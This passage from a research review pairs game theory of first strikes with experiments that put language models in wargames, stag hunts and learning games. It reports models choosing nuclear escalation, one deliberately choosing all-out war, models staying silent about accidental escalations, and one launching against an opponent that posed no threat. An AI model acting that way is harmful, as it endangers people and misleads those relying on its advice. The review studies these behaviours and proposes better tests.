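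In his main example, the other agent is a known aggressor that will attack in every step after the first, and each attack succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The agent has a 90 per cent chance of surviving any step without an attack on it, and its own strikes succeed 90 per cent of the time. Over three steps, it is alive at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. With only these two agents present, striking is better by 0.72 steps.

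Now suppose that somebody else may be around. The worst case for striking is an unseen agent that would destroy the aggressor anyway, and would then protect our agent if it had done nothing but attack it if it had struck. In this case doing nothing is better by almost 0.9 steps. If the chance that an unseen agent acts is w, striking is sure to remain the better choice as long as

0.72(1 − w) ≥ 0.9w,

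which means as long as w is at most 0.445. Below that limit, striking is better whatever the agent believes about who might be out there and what they might do. Above it, some beliefs favour doing nothing, while others still favour striking.

Over six later steps the limit falls to 0.398, and over two hundred to 0.039. The advantage of striking levels off at a gain of about 7.3 steps, because even an agent without enemies has a one in ten chance of dying in each step. The possible benefit of an unseen protector keeps growing, to about 179 steps. The limit falls this far only if the protector can make survival almost certain. If protection could raise the chance of surviving a step only to 95 per cent, the limit over two hundred steps would be about 0.3. If Dam rules out help altogether, the limit is 0.474.

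Dam classes Chassang and Padró i Miquel's work among the models with a known list of players. In the exit game, unseen agents that punish attackers lower F and W, and unseen agents that protect victims raise S, much as a conditional alliance does. But unseen agents can also make striking safer than it looks. In another of Dam's examples, a strike reveals the agent to a weak enemy, which attacks it before a strong enemy does. The strong enemy is then slightly less likely to find the agent still there, which is enough to make it go elsewhere. As a result, the agent can expect to be alive at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps instead of 1.97.

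## How AI agents behave when striking first pays

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, may imitate what people have written about war or follow the tone of their instructions, rather than simply compare payoffs as players in formal models of conflict do. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises and in simple games played for points, and have also run stag hunts between programs that learn by trial and error.

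### Simulated nuclear crises

For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had the language models GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attack to all-out nuclear war. Before choosing, each model wrote an assessment of the crisis and a forecast of the other's move. It also announced an intention, which it did not have to keep. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne scored the options on a scale where 450 is a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Actions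 at the nuclear levels carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that pushed them up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was unintended.

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Claude won eight of its 12 games against the other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini won four. Of its 12, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

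Eighteen of the 21 games included an accident. No model told its opponent that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a private misreading of this kind can lead to permanent war. Gemini overestimated its opponents' aggression by an average of 55 points on the scale, while GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points.

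### The first-strike scenario

One of the seven scenarios resembles Schelling's problem. Each side reads that its opponent is preparing a massive nuclear attack and may launch within hours. The side that strikes first will probably survive and dominate, while hesitating risks annihilation. The game lasts at most 15 turns.

Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4 against GPT-5.2. It said the window for preemption was closing and its opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row. This was the only time in the tournament that a model deliberately chose all-out war. In a five-turn game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, one step below all-out war, but an accident escalated it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had de-escalated in the same scenario when the deadline was not enforced.

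Playing against Gemini, Claude first returned its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Its briefing rated the intelligence as only moderately reliable, and Claude reasoned that acting on a false report could start the war it was trying to prevent. On turn 4, it wrote that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, and de-escalated. Gemini de-escalated in response. Claude then gradually escalated beyond Gemini and won.

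Two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear wars happened in this scenario, and the third happened in one where defeat meant the overthrow of the government. GPT-5.2's results show how much of the difference may come from the deadline.

| Scenario | Deadline | Highest level GPT-5.2 reached |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an alliance | none | 125–250 |
| Rising and declining power | none | 175–450 |
| Race for minerals | 15 turns | 450–725 |
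| Standoff over a territory | 12 turns | 850–950 |
| Survival of the government | 20 turns | 725–1,000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | 950–1,000 |

The first-strike scenario produced the highest levels, but the standoff, in which nobody reports an imminent attack, came close. Since each deadline came with its own story, Payne could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories.

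### How far the prompt dictated the answer

The prompt presents an attack by the other side as almost certain and makes S, the basic game's payoff for being attacked first, the worst possible. It includes the warning that "failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". A player who believes this should strike, so Gemini's attack shows little except that it believed the text. Claude held back because it doubted the text. Its doubt was justified, since both sides had received the same report before either had acted. The prompt supplied the fear whose origin theories of strategic risk try to explain.

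The scoring rules also differ from the story. They include no special reward for striking first, and waiting does not bring annihilation. A side gains territory whenever it escalates further than its opponent, even if the opponent is peaceful. The rules therefore give each side a reason to escalate out of greed as well as fear. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

An experiment can tell the two motives apart by removing the danger, as Simunovic and colleagues did when they let only one player press the button. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine language models a comparable choice. The model advises a nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a country that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. In one version the model's side is already winning easily, so a launch is unnecessary. GPT-5.2 launched in all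 30 runs of this version, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. The models were told that the nuclear power's leaders expected to win, which may explain many of the launches. Still, if a model launches when it faces no danger, fear may not be the reason it strikes a dangerous opponent.

Touchent also changed the language in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to reason, keeping the English prompt and the payoffs the same. The model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese, a gap that no theory based on payoffs alone can explain.

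Alarming language may affect models less outside a game that somebody has to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for advice in 76 crises, then added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7. It did not change significantly for the other five, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. When the same question was asked five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. A single game in each scenario, as in much of Payne's tournament, is therefore weak evidence of how a model usually behaves.

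### Stag hunts between language models

Stag hunts keep the payoff structure but drop the nuclear story. Hunting stag corresponds to staying peaceful, hunting hare to attacking, and the payoff from hunting stag alone to S.

Recent models mostly choose the better equilibrium in the stag hunt. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 13 models play single games without communication and told each that the other player was a copy of itself. On a scale where 0 is the worse equilibrium and 1 the best joint outcome, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the stag hunt. Two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, scored between 0.7 and 0.9. However, a player who knows it faces a copy of itself has less reason to fear betrayal than a government facing a rival.

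Models become more cautious when others seem unreliable. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, ran repeated stag hunts with seven models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Players moved in turn and saw each other's reported choices, but the experimenters secretly reversed some players' choices. In groups of five that needed three stag hunters, enough players originally chose stag in 97 per cent of rounds when one player's choices were reversed, and in 78 per cent when four players' were. Most models therefore kept choosing stag, but less often as they saw more hares. This matches the theory that a player compares the chance of betrayal with a cutoff.

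Whether the cutoff moves with S is less clear. In this experiment, stag paid 4 if the hunt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and hare paid 2, so stag was worth choosing only if a player thought success at least 50 per cent likely. The same calculation gives 30 per cent for the four-player game in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) and 60 per cent for the ten-player game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026). But a failed stag hunter gets 0 in all three games, so they don't test the effect of S. Comparing their results would also mix the effect of the payoffs with those of group size and communication rules.

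In one study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models did respond to payoffs in roughly the right way. They learned how similar their opponent was to them and cooperated if the similarity was high enough. When the benefit of cooperation rose, they cooperated with less similar opponents. When all the payoffs grew in proportion, their behaviour hardly changed. Such scaling doesn't change the critical probability either, since it depends only on the ratio of the two losses. The experiments did not vary the loss from betrayal alone.

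### A test with private information

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, came closest to testing a global game. Fifty GPT-5 agents decided whether to join a project at a cost they all knew. Each agent also had a private value for joining, and the payoff from joining rose with the number of others who joined. In equilibrium, each agent joins if its value is above a cutoff, so the number who join should fall from 50 at the lowest cost to none at the highest.

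When joining depended only a little on what others did, the agents came close to this. A line fitted to their choices fell from 45 to 3, but it fell only from 34 to 14 when joining depended heavily on others. Seeing earlier rounds helped when the cost had risen or fallen steadily, and much less when it had changed erratically. The researchers concluded that the agents were extending a trend more than reasoning about one another.

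The game has private information, but unlike in the global games of Carlsson and van Damme, the agents' values are independent, as they are in Baliga and Sjöström's arms race. The agents also cannot strike first. The result still suggests that GPT-5 would stop partway through a fear spiral, as people seem to have done in Khan's experiment.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Reinforcement learning programs try actions and repeat those that earn rewards. Economists have long studied similar processes. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori and colleagues showed that if players usually copy what has worked but occasionally make mistakes, the population ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run. In the basic game, that equilibrium is peace, because about two thirds of the players would have to err at once to turn peace into war, but only about one third to turn war into peace. If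 S falls from 30 to 0, the proportions swap and the risk-dominant equilibrium becomes war.

A single pair of learners often reaches the same outcome for a simpler reason. At first, both choose roughly at random, so each faces an opponent who attacks about half the time, and the risk-dominant action earns more. In the basic game, staying peaceful then earns 55 on average and attacking earns 50. If S is 0, peace earns only 40, and the learners drift towards attacking. Unlike players in the exit game, the learners receive S many times before they settle.

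*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) uses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters get 5 each, a hare hunter gets 2 and a lone stag hunter loses 5. A learner needs to be 70 per cent sure that its partner will hunt stag before hunting stag is worthwhile, and this threshold would fall to 40 per cent if a lone stag hunter lost nothing. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) similarly attributes the tendency of simple learning programs toward the safe equilibrium to the loss a player suffers when its partner deviates.

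But the outcome also depends on the learning rule. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse learners settled on the risk-dominant outcome and earned about 20 together, while less risk-averse learners reached the better outcome and earned about 60. The strongly risk-averse learners lost less when a partner behaved erratically.

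Two other experiments used payoffs for which the required confidence is exactly one half, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), three algorithms reached the better equilibrium in all 30 runs, and the others did not converge consistently. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), pairs of learners labelled AI always ended up hunting hare, while most pairings that included simulated humans ended up hunting stag.

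### What a better test would vary

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these experiments, and results from earlier versions don't reliably predict how later ones behave. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found that cooperation fell from 50 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's models, it rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. Performance in coordination games varied much less between models.

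Better reasoning could make peace more or less likely. An AI agent that follows the elimination argument to the end will attack in cases where one that stops after two steps would not. But it will also recognise when the other side has good reason to hold back.

A direct test could use the basic game, with Π = 80, F = 60 and W = 40, and change only S. Under common knowledge, changing S should not matter, but under strategic risk, models should begin to attack when S falls below 20. A control in which the opponent cannot attack would show how many strikes come from greed. To make it a global game, the experimenters could give each model its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, the extra cost of attacking. They could then test the theory's prediction that the cutoff below which models attack rises from −5 to 10 when S falls from 30 to 0. Other runs could give both sides the same reading, to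 see whether shared information changes the outcome.

The opponent should sometimes be a copy of the agent being tested and sometimes an unknown model, since fear depends on doubt about the other player. The prompt should state the payoffs without urging the agent to win or to act before it is too late. Experimenters should repeat every condition many times, in several languages, with and without a story about nuclear war.
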